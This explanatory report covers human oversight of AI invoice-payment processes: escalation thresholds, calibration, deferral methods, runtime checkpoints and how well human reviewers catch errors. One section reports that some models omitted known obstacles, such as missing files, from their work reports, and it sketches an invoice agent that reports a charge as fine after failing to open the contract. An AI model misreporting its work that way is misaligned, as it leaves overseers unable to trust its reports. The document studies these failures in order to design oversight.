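L > 3 / (0.049 − 0.01) ≈ €77

so it should escalate every invoice on which an error would lose more than €77. That would be a very large number of reviews, which is why companies look for better information about p.

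The loss L depends on how much of the money the company can recover. If the company pays a €2,000 invoice twice and its regular supplier credits 95% of the duplicate against later bills, the loss is €100 and the limit is 4%. If the €2,000 goes to a fraudster and the company recovers none of it, the loss is €2,000 and the limit is 1.15%.

For the largest payments, a fixed trigger is better than any score. Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs €30 of staff time and leaves a 0.1% chance of error. For a payment of €400,000, the call is worthwhile if the chance of error without it is above about 0.11%. To show with 95% confidence that the automatic process has an error rate below that, the company would need roughly 2,800 comparable payments without an error. Few companies make that many, so most cannot show that a high confidence score on such a payment is reliable.

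Fixed triggers also keep working when a model changes, and an auditor can check them by reading them. But they don't use most of the information the process has about an invoice. A fraudster who learns the amount limit can stay just below it. The cleaning firm from the earlier example is a familiar supplier with a familiar account and a modest bill, so an overcharge based on last year's contract would set off none of the three triggers.

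### Confidence scores

With a confidence threshold, a case goes to a person when the model's confidence is below a set level. Engineers can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading the probability it gives to its answer, by prompting it to state a percentage, or by running it many times on the same case and counting how often the answers agree, which is called self-consistency.

The cost rule needs calibrated confidence figures. For example, about 98% of decisions with 98% confidence should be right. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured calibration in models that judged which of two texts people would prefer. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points when confidence was taken from its answer probabilities, and by nearly as much when it stated a percentage. A much smaller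 model's stated percentages were no better than chance at separating its right judgements from its wrong ones.

GPT-4-turbo is an old model, and a choice between pay, hold and query is less subjective than a preference between two texts. But the invoice process needs far more precision than those tests did. With a limit of 1.75%, if decisions marked "99% confident" were right only 96% of the time, all such invoices would have to be escalated.

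How well self-consistency predicts accuracy depends on the task. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models answered each question 20 times. The share of matching answers was a useful guide to accuracy on school mathematics problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. On the medical questions, accuracy barely changed with that share until all 20 answers matched. Even then, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%, because a model that has learned something false can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

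On the medical questions, a policy that treated 90% agreement as a 90% chance of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the paper's best learning method, but it was competitive on the mathematics problems. A company can't tell in advance which kind of task it has, so it should compare agreement scores with audited outcomes before using them to decide which invoices a person sees.

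### Learning when to defer

Confidence thresholds do not account for differences in how accurate reviewers are, either from one reviewer to another or from one kind of case to another. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model together with a second function that assigns each case to the model or a human expert. When all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Adding a cost for each review gives the cost rule above, except that r can differ from case to case.

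That difference can be large. Suppose clerks make mistakes on 0.5% of domestic invoices and 8% of invoices with Polish contracts. If a mistake costs €400, the limit is 1.25% for domestic invoices and 8.75% for Polish ones. A single limit of 1.75% would send the clerks many Polish invoices that the process handles better than they do.

Mozannar and Sontag use a small constructed example to argue for training the model together with the function that decides when to defer to a person. The example has two groups of data, and a human expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The model can only separate classes with a straight line, which works for the smaller group but not the larger. If the model is trained alone, its line is a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. Training it with the deferral function produces a system that sends the larger group to the expert and a model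 that fits the smaller one.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider a model that specialises in the cases it keeps unsuitable for real operations. Such a model performs worst on the cases it normally hands over, and if half the clerks are ill, it has to handle those cases itself. This seems the better argument for the invoice company, since its staff levels change every week and the supplier of its language model will not retrain it to complement the clerks.

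Alves and colleagues train one model to make the decision and another to predict which analyst would get a case right. An optimiser then assigns the cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit for that day. Training needs only one analyst's past decision per case, which company records normally contain. In simulated fraud reviews with teams of nine analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The analysts were synthetic, and most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, so the saving with real analysts could be quite different.

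Later methods account for the reviewer's time running out during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's accuracy vary with the work already done and keeps the total workload between a lower and an upper limit. Saketos and colleagues model the queue. Their rule defers a case when the expected loss from accepting the model's answer exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the delay that one more case causes for the cases behind it. If a backlog means each additional invoice adds €10 in late-payment charges, the invoice company's limit rises from 1.75% to (3 + 4 + 10) / 400, or 4.25%. The €4 is the expected loss from reviewer error, which Saketos and colleagues leave out because they assume experts are always right.

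*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most deferral rules come from a fixed set of past cases. A rule that keeps learning after launch can get stuck on a wrong estimate, because the company finds out whether a decision was right only if someone reviews it. If the first few invoices at some confidence level happen to be correct, the rule starts to accept that level automatically, and no more reviews come in to show that the early results were luck. In the experiments by Saketos and colleagues, a method that relied on simple averages failed in this way. Their own method uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it keeps sending cases at a poorly known level to experts until it has enough results. The invoice company's random audit sample also helps, because it covers invoices that no detector flagged.

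### Guaranteeing an error rate

A company may want a guarantee about the decisions it lets through without human review, for example that at most 2% of automatic payments are wrong. Conformal and related methods use past cases with known answers, called a calibration set, to choose a threshold that provides a statistical guarantee of this kind.

*Trust or Escalate* applies this to models that judge pairs of texts. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a chance δ that the guarantee may fail. For each confidence threshold, the method counts the n calibration cases above it and the k cases among them on which the model disagreed with people. It then computes an upper limit on the true disagreement rate:

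R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n cases if the true rate is R. The method starts with a strict threshold and lowers it step by step as long as R⁺ stays at or below α. The model abstains when its confidence in a case is below the final threshold.

To obtain better confidence scores, Jung and colleagues show the model a few past choices by each of several human annotators, ask it to judge as each of them would, and average the results. Low confidence then means that the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4-turbo, this roughly halved the calibration gap on the chatbot answers. Jung and colleagues also arrange the judges in a cascade, in which a small, cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if its confidence is too low. In a business process, a case would go to a person only if the strongest model's confidence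 was also too low.

They tested the method on summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration cases, a target of 90% agreement with people, and δ set to 10%. They repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Method | Runs that met the 90% target | Cases judged without abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4, accepted at 90% confidence or more | 42.0% | 89.6% |
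| GPT-4, threshold set on the observed calibration error alone | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Cascade with the upper limit R⁺ | 90.8% | 55.7% |

The third row shows why the upper limit matters. A threshold that just meets the target on 500 past cases will miss it on new ones about half the time. The full method met the target at about the rate set by δ and judged nearly as many cases. On real chatbot conversations, it met a target of 85% in 91.0% of runs, judged 63.2% of cases and needed GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its judgements. People also agreed with one another less on the cases where the models abstained (82% against 90%), which suggests that those cases were harder.

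The guarantee from Jung and colleagues holds with 90% probability for the calibration set a company has drawn. This is closer to what a company needs than many conformal guarantees, which hold only on average over all the calibration sets it might have drawn.

Payments require much stricter targets than 85% or 90%, and stricter targets need more data. If the company audits 500 invoices above its threshold and finds five wrong (1%), the upper limit on the error rate with δ at 10% is about 1.8%. The company could then promise an error rate of at most 2%, but not 1.5%.

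The guarantee also covers the average of the accepted invoices, while the cost rule applies to each invoice. A group with an average error rate of 1% can include some invoices with a 5% chance of being wrong, which a clerk should review. The guarantee doesn't take amounts into account either, so a wrong payment of €400,000 counts the same as one of €4. The company can use the cost rule and fixed triggers to choose which invoices go to a clerk, and a calibrated bound to check the error rate of the rest.

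### Why an alarm should tighten the limits

All these thresholds come from past cases and assume that new cases are like them. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and then judging answers from other chatbots. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs, with slightly more abstentions. This was a fairly mild change, since the judges, the task and the kind of conversation stayed the same.

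The outdated contract index is a worse case, because the 1,000 extra errors it causes each day have normal scores and never reach a clerk. Wrong payments rise from 98 to 1,098 of the 8,657 made automatically, or 12.7%, far above the promised 2%.

The audit sample would raise an alarm within about a day. Finding the cause may take much longer, and until then the company should assume that its scores are too optimistic. If the new errors resemble the old ones, it can calculate the adjustment. A rise in the overall error rate from 4.9% to 8% multiplies the odds of error by

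(0.08 / 0.92) / (0.049 / 0.951) ≈ 1.69

An invoice that the detector scores at 1.04% then has a true chance of about 1.75%, so the company should lower its score limit from 1.75% to about 1.0%.

A stricter limit doesn't help with the outdated index, because the new errors have good scores and would pass it too. The company has to escalate these invoices by what they have in common. If the traces show that the errors began with Tuesday night's rebuild, every proposed payment that relied on the rebuilt index should go to a person, whatever its score.

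Tighter limits send more work to the clerks just when they are busiest. A rule that accounts for the queue escalates less as the backlog grows, which is sensible on an ordinary day but dangerous during a fault. An alarm should therefore override the queue rule, and invoices that the clerks can't reach in time should wait unpaid, because a few late-payment charges cost less than paying 12.7% of invoices wrongly.

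### Confident about the wrong document

Most research on when a model should defer to a person considers a single model that has the whole case. In a process that combines several AI components, the last component receives only what the earlier ones pass on. For example, a language model may be 99% confident that a cleaning firm's rate matches the contract, and be right about the contract it received, but an earlier component may have passed on the wrong one.

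Suppose the retriever finds the right contract 90% of the time for invoices of this type. With the right contract the model decides correctly 99% of the time, and with the wrong one it is right half the time by luck. The chance of a correct decision is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

The chance of error is 5.9%, more than three times the limit for escalation, while the model's own confidence puts it at 1%.

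The control logic therefore has to combine the uncertainty of all the components, and the method it uses can determine whether a decision is sent to a person. The table compares simple methods for two invoices, optimistically assuming that each component's confidence is calibrated.

| Method | Estimated chance of error, all five components 99% confident | Same, but the retriever only 90% confident |
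|---|---|---|
| Use the last component's confidence | 1% | 1% |
| Use the lowest confidence in the chain | 1% | 10% |
| Multiply all five | 4.9% | 13.5% |

The last component's confidence does not reflect the doubt about the contract. The lowest confidence does, but it leaves out small doubts that add up. Multiplying the five confidences includes every doubt, and it gives the right average for this process because the example assumes independent errors. But at a loss of €400, this method would escalate every invoice, even those on which all five components are 99% confident. It also overstates the risk when one blurred scan lowers several scores at once. In a real process, some scores are not probabilities at all. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.78 does not mean a 78% chance that the contract is the right one.

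Running the whole chain several times and counting how often the results agree avoids these conversions. This would catch an invoice if the document reader gave different amounts on different runs, but it would miss last year's contract if the retriever returned it every time. The medical exam results show that agreement can be weak evidence of a correct answer when a model repeats its mistake. Using different models for the runs helps only partly, because their errors overlap.

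A more targeted test changes the input that seems doubtful. The control logic could run the comparison with each of the two highest-ranked contracts for that supplier, then escalate if the decisions differ. With the cleaning firm's invoice, one contract would lead to payment and the other to a hold. This test requires one more model call and no probabilities, but it fails if the current contract is missing from the index.

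The company could also train a small model on audited invoices to predict whether the final decision was wrong. Its inputs would include the reader's confidence, the gap in similarity between the two best contracts, the results of the boundary checks and the fraud score. The model learns how uncertainty at different steps combines, because its training labels describe the outcome of the whole process. The daily audit of 200 invoices finds nearly 300 wrong decisions a month, enough to train a simple model with a handful of inputs. The company has to check the model again after any component changes, because that component's scores may then mean something different.

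None of these methods can catch an error that no component has flagged as uncertain. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* argues that language models used as verifiers check whether an output looks reasonable, so they systematically pass outputs that are fluent but wrong. It offers no experiment to support this, but Zheng and colleagues' results on independent data sources suggest the same. For the invoice process, a date check on the contract is probably more useful than a better confidence score.

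An easy precaution is to keep a record of any uncertainty with the invoice throughout processing. If the document reader guesses a digit, it attaches a flag, and a later component may remove the flag only after checking the amount against another source.

### Do agents report their own trouble?

An agent could in principle escalate decisions to a person itself. It has information that no score captures, such as the fact that a contract file would not open. But some agents leave such information out of their reports.

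OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 with a system card, which reports the results of its safety tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the omissions increased in two tests and concerned obstacles that had blocked the work, such as a missing file. Instructions that the company added to Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

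In accounts payable, the equivalent is an agent that can't open the contract, judges the rate from earlier invoices, and reports that the charge is in order. The clerk who reads the report has no reason to look further. Better models don't necessarily fix this, since these models were stronger than their predecessor and omitted more.

Instructions are still worth writing. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide for developers recommends telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and to state them. The model should stop and ask when something blocks it, when the scope of the task changes substantially or when the user has to make a decision, and it should check before any irreversible action. OpenAI also says GPT-6 Astra can ask a question in Codex while it continues work that doesn't depend on the answer,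 and waits for a reply on consequential decisions. An invoice agent that worked this way could ask about a new bank account and process other invoices in the meantime.

That leaves the model to judge which actions are consequential, and it may not count a payment of €1,250. The company should instead list the actions that always need approval. *Scalable Runtime Governance* describes instructions in a prompt as advisory because they work only if the model complies. A rule in ordinary code applies whether or not the model complies. If the trace records a failed contract lookup with no later success, the control logic can escalate the invoice regardless of what the agent reported. The company can also compare failed calls in the trace with the reports that followed them to measure how often its agents mention a failure.

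### SAFR, a checkpoint before every action

A process has to combine fixed triggers, scores and reports of failed lookups before it sends a payment. *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) describes a point where this can happen. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed the white paper with banks and financial technology companies and published it on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" refers to the moment when an agent tries to act, as opposed to the tests before launch.

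SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision by an agent and its execution. The agent's proposal arrives in a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that work with this record:

- Agent identity ties the proposal to a registered agent, and this check comes before any other.
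- The controls repository is the institution's own rulebook, with rules from its policies, the law, its products and the instructions of its customers.
- The disposition engine tests the proposal against the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- The audit log keeps a record of every decision, to which the system can add but which nobody can alter unnoticed.

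An "observe" outcome means that the action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. In the invoice process, the engine could deny a payment from an unregistered agent and escalate a payment that would go to a new bank account. It could execute a routine payment with a 0.5% chance of error. For a payment with a 1.5% chance, just below the limit, it could choose "observe" so that auditors can check more of these payments.

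A company can have the agent produce the record before each action, or place a gateway in front of the bank's systems to intercept the agent's requests. The gateway suits agents that a company already runs or rents. It also helps when agents omit things, because it receives the actual payment request regardless of what the agent reports.

The checkpoint is only as reliable as its rules and the evidence in the record. If the record for the cleaning firm's invoice cites last year's contract and the rate is within that contract, the engine will approve the payment unless a rule compares the dates. The institution also has to set its own limits for escalation, for example with the cost rule. Mastercard, Visa, OCBC and other firms contributed examples of use, including payments by agents within set mandates. These examples are evidence that firms can build such checkpoints, but much weaker evidence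 that the checkpoints reduce losses. Measuring that would require error rates from before and after the checkpoints were introduced.

SAFR is not regulatory guidance, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because the same regulator's earlier voluntary frameworks, beginning with its 2018 principles on fairness and accountability in AI, came to shape its discussions with the firms it supervises. This is a forecast by commentators. A company outside Singapore's financial sector has even less reason to treat SAFR as an obligation, but it can still borrow the design.

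## Do human reviewers catch the errors sent to them?

The detector in the earlier example sends clerks 1,343 invoices a day, of which 392 are wrong. The cost rule assumed that clerks err on 1% of the cases they review. To stay at 1% on these invoices, they would have to find about 97% of the errors, and few studies of people who check automated work report a rate that high.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, as when a clerk approves the cleaning firm's overcharge. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right, which leads a clerk to hold a correct payment. A needless hold usually causes only a short delay, so automation bias is the more expensive problem here.

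### Experiments with professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had performed well in an earlier test. One group decided alone. A second group saw recommendations from a model that ignored gender and nationality. The third group saw recommendations from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers warned this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

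Participants followed the two models equally often, despite the warning. With the biased model, their choices shifted against women and Italians. But they also often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. People can evidently override a model often and still fail to override it in the right cases, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they are reviewing well.

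Clerks should do better than that, because they can usually check a rate against the contract, while nothing in an application shows for certain who will work harder. But reviewers can still miss errors when the answer is checkable. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers took part, and that they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they believed an AI had given it.

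Estimates of how often professionals accept wrong advice vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in only about 7% of cases among pathologists, who made their own assessment before they saw the AI's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong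 advice.

The choice of participants explains part of this range. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine paid crowd workers to do tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found none all used experts on tasks from their own field. When experts doing realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. This suggests that clerks who know their suppliers may be less prone to it. The mammogram experiment is a reason not to rely too much on expertise, and its share of wrong suggestions (30%) was close to the 29% among flagged invoices. However, a clerk knows that something about the invoice raised a flag, while the radiologists had no such hint.

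Human reviewers do catch errors in some offices and clinics. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human editing reduced clinically significant errors by about 88%, from 63.6% to 7.8%. In that setting, most drafts were wrong and the editor had probably heard the conversation. Omissions were harder to find because an editor has to notice something that isn't there. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists who oversaw a model usually spotted its made-up statements, and the combination produced fewer errors overall.

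### People miss more when errors are rare

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments repeated the result with luggage X-rays, skin lesions and road hazards. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

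The evidence closest to office work comes from people who classify images for pay or prizes. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app. The users looked for cancerous blood cells, which made up 20% of the images they had to label. When cancerous cells also made up 20% of the practice images with known answers, users missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones.

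In older data from students, the average miss rate reached 51% when 10% of the images were cancerous. Taking the majority answer of seven students made this worse. If each reviewer misses an error with probability q, a majority of three misses it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is higher than q whenever q is above one half. A company that sends doubtful payments to three clerks and counts votes could therefore stop fewer errors than one clerk would.

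People may miss rare targets because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached that conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after tracking the attention of 60 people as they searched for common and rare targets. People checking invoices are as likely to get bored as people in a laboratory. But finding a faint shape in a picture is a different skill from comparing two hourly rates, so the study is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in invoice checking than to its size.

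If it does, choosing which invoices to review has a benefit beyond saving labour. About 4.9% of all invoices are wrong, compared with 29% of flagged ones, so a clerk who sees only flagged invoices finds an error in about one of every three or four. Improving the process reduces this benefit. If the company halved its error rate to 2.45%, the same detector would still flag about 1,170 invoices a day, but only 17% of them would be wrong. The clerks would have almost as much work but see errors less often, and might well miss a larger share of them.

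### How often people approve agents' requests

Coding agents often ask users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read some requests. However, they may reject a plan simply because they want something else.

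A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a wrong approval had no consequences for them. Each was trying to finish a coding task and saw a single dangerous request among many routine ones, whereas a clerk's whole job is to review invoices, nearly a third of which are wrong. The 13.6% figure is a plausible warning about approvals that interrupt other work, but too pessimistic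 as a forecast for a dedicated review team.

Other evidence also shows people approving actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants with ordinary permission prompts approved 40% of actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who had first written their own permission rules approved 67% of the such actions that reached a prompt, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the rules had already settled the others. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

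*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A company should therefore be careful with software that uses past approvals to decide which requests it can stop showing to reviewers. The approval rate can also reveal weak review. Because 29% of flagged invoices are wrong, a clerk who approves 97% of them can catch at most about a tenth of the errors.

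### A team with no time to spare

At three minutes each, 1,343 reviews take 67 hours. Ten reviewers with seven hours a day for this work have 70 hours between them, so they are busy 96% of the time. That is enough time in total, but invoices arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. When several difficult ones arrive together, a queue forms, and the team has only 4% of its time to clear it.

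For one reviewer, the simplest queue model gives the average wait as

W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time per review and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes that invoices arrive at random throughout the working day and that review times vary widely around the average. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table also gives the wait when ten reviewers take cases from one shared queue, under the same assumptions.

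| Share of time busy | Average wait, each reviewer has a separate queue | Average wait, ten reviewers share a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 96% | 71 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 29 minutes |

Sharing a queue helps a great deal, because an invoice then waits only when all ten clerks are busy. But if only one clerk reads Polish, invoices with Polish contracts must wait for that clerk even when the others are free. If the process runs around the clock and clerks work a single shift, most of the day's flagged invoices will already be waiting when the clerks arrive.

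Even a shared queue can't make up for absent reviewers. If one of the ten is ill, the other nine have 63 hours between them, and 83 invoices are left over at the end of each day.

Drift has a larger effect. If the overall error rate rises to 8%, the detector flags 1,560 invoices a day, of which 640 are wrong and 920 are correct. Reviewing them takes 78 hours, and the team can handle only 1,400 a day, so the backlog grows by 160 a day. The CUSUM described earlier takes three days on average to detect this rise, by which time 480 invoices are waiting. Once engineers have fixed the fault, the team has room for only 57 extra reviews a day and needs more than eight working days to catch up. If the company also lowers the limit for escalation during the fault, as it should, the backlog grows faster.

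Some systems approve a case automatically when nobody responds in time. During the drift, 41% of flagged invoices are wrong, so approving 160 of them a day without review would let through about 66 errors a day. If clerks catch 70% of the errors they see, they would have stopped about 46 of those.

An AI system's accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers a company needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one system needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day, the difference is 960 reviews.

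Reviewers may also become less reliable as the number of cases rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each escalated action, and finds that safety is highest at an escalation rate below 100%. Beyond that rate, the harm from tiring the reviewer outweighs the benefit of checking another case. The model used scored data from agents but no human reviewers, so a company can't use it to find its own best escalation rate. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) refers to work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out. For example, a fraudster might send dozens of slightly odd invoices to tire the reviewer before sending the fraudulent one.

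### How many errors review stops

Review can stop an error only if the detector flags it and the clerk then recognises it. With 80% of errors flagged and 70% of those caught, the net catch rate is

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Of 490 wrong invoices a day, clerks stop about 274 and 216 get through. The detector misses 98 of these, and clerks approve the other 118. This assumes that clerks catch 70% of the wrong invoices sent to them, which is somewhat better than the 60–65% that the blood-cell labellers achieved and well below the 88% reduction in the edited clinical notes.

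| Share of flagged errors that clerks catch | Errors stopped a day | Errors remaining a day |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 353 | 137 |
| 70% | 274 | 216 |
| 50% | 196 | 294 |
| 13.6%, as in the test of coding agents | 53 | 437 |

If the company can improve the clerks' reviews, doing so costs less than making the detector more sensitive. Raising the clerks' catch rate from 70% to 80% would leave 176 errors a day uncaught, with no additional reviews. Using the detector setting that flags 90% of errors would leave 181, but would require 3,294 reviews a day and about 24 reviewers.

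These figures also change the cost rule for escalation. If clerks catch a share m of errors and needless holds cost almost nothing, a review pays when

p × m × L > c

where p is again the chance of an error, L the loss and c the cost of a review. With a loss of €400, a cost of €3 and m at 70%, the limit is 1.07%, lower than the earlier 1.75%. The earlier rule charged the clerk with a 1% chance of error on every case, whereas a clerk who wrongly approves an invoice leaves it no worse than if nobody had looked. If clerks catch only 30% of errors, the limit rises to 2.5%.

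At a loss of €400 per error, the more sensitive setting is therefore still worth using if clerks catch at least 30% of the errors in the 1,951 invoices it adds to the review. Reviewing every invoice is still not worthwhile, because the last 6,706 contain only 49 errors. Clerks who catch 70% of those would prevent losses of about €13,700 at a cost of €20,100, and they would probably catch fewer when errors are that rare.

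*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to US food-assistance payments. Its simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of those. If reviewers correct only 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reach their payment-error target is 17 when people review only flagged cases and 24 when they also review some unflagged ones. Reviewing unflagged cases finds errors that the AI missed, so the result depends less on the AI's detection rate. Because the correction rates are assumed, only a trial could show whether reviewers achieve them.

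### Should anyone rely on human oversight?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, and other critics argue that mandatory human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. When an organisation can point to a person who signs off each decision, the public and the regulator may accept a system they would otherwise reject. Oversight also shifts responsibility to a reviewer who has little chance of catching the errors. The invoice company would risk both problems if it told its auditors that "a person checks every risky payment" without mentioning the 118 errors a day that those people approve.

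Regulators and many practitioners hold that oversight can work if an organisation designs it well. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes that people increasingly see human involvement as a necessary safeguard against risks such as biased algorithms and misclassification (EDPS, 2025). HIIG, a German research institute, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A supplier's letter explaining an unusual charge is such a case. No fixed rule covers it, but a clerk can phone the supplier.

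The Parliament Magazine describes child-welfare workers in the UK who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, but also an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article calls for mandatory tests of human oversight. A policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) takes the same approach and adds that nobody should rely on oversight that fails such a test.

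That condition answers much of the critics' argument, because an organisation that publishes a measured catch rate can no longer use a reviewer's signature as proof of safety. But if a test shows that clerks stop 56% of errors, someone still has to decide whether a process that lets the other 44% through should run at all. On the evidence so far, a company should rely on human review to catch only the share of errors that reviewers caught in its tests, and expect that share to fall when reviewers are overloaded or errors become rare.

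### Planted errors

A company can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch by planting wrong cases, called seeded errors, among the real ones and keeping a record of the right answers. Seeding errors may also improve the catch rate. Airports already do this with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and afterwards notifies the screener that they were fake.

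Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the method with students who searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the targets in 250 ordinary displays when these were mixed with 50 that had a known target and gave immediate feedback, with almost no increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved more for the kind planted more often. Planting typing errors in invoices would therefore do little to help clerks notice an expired contract. The daily audit finds nearly 300 real errors a month, and the company can plant copies of those instead, provided the software can never pay the copies.

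Epping and colleagues also found that feedback helped. When half of the practice images contained cancerous cells, instead of 20%, users missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for invoices, because a needless hold costs far less than a wrong payment. But the benefit may be small, because errors already make up 29% of flagged invoices.

Reviewing 40 planted errors a day takes two hours and raises the share of time the team is busy from 96% to 99%, which more than triples the average wait. It gives the company 200 results a week, enough to measure a catch rate of 70% to within about six percentage points. A second clerk could also recheck a random sample of flagged invoices that the first clerk approved. If clerks catch 70% of errors, about 11% of the flagged invoices they approve are wrong, so rechecking 100 a week would find about 11 real errors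 of the kinds clerks currently miss.

### Changing what the clerk sees

A clerk who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own assessment first, which may help explain why automation bias was uncommon. But they were reluctant to change that assessment even when the AI was right, so the method replaces some wrong approvals with wrong rejections. It also takes longer, because the clerk has to read the whole invoice. The company could use it for large payments and new bank accounts, and have a second person settle any disagreement with the AI.

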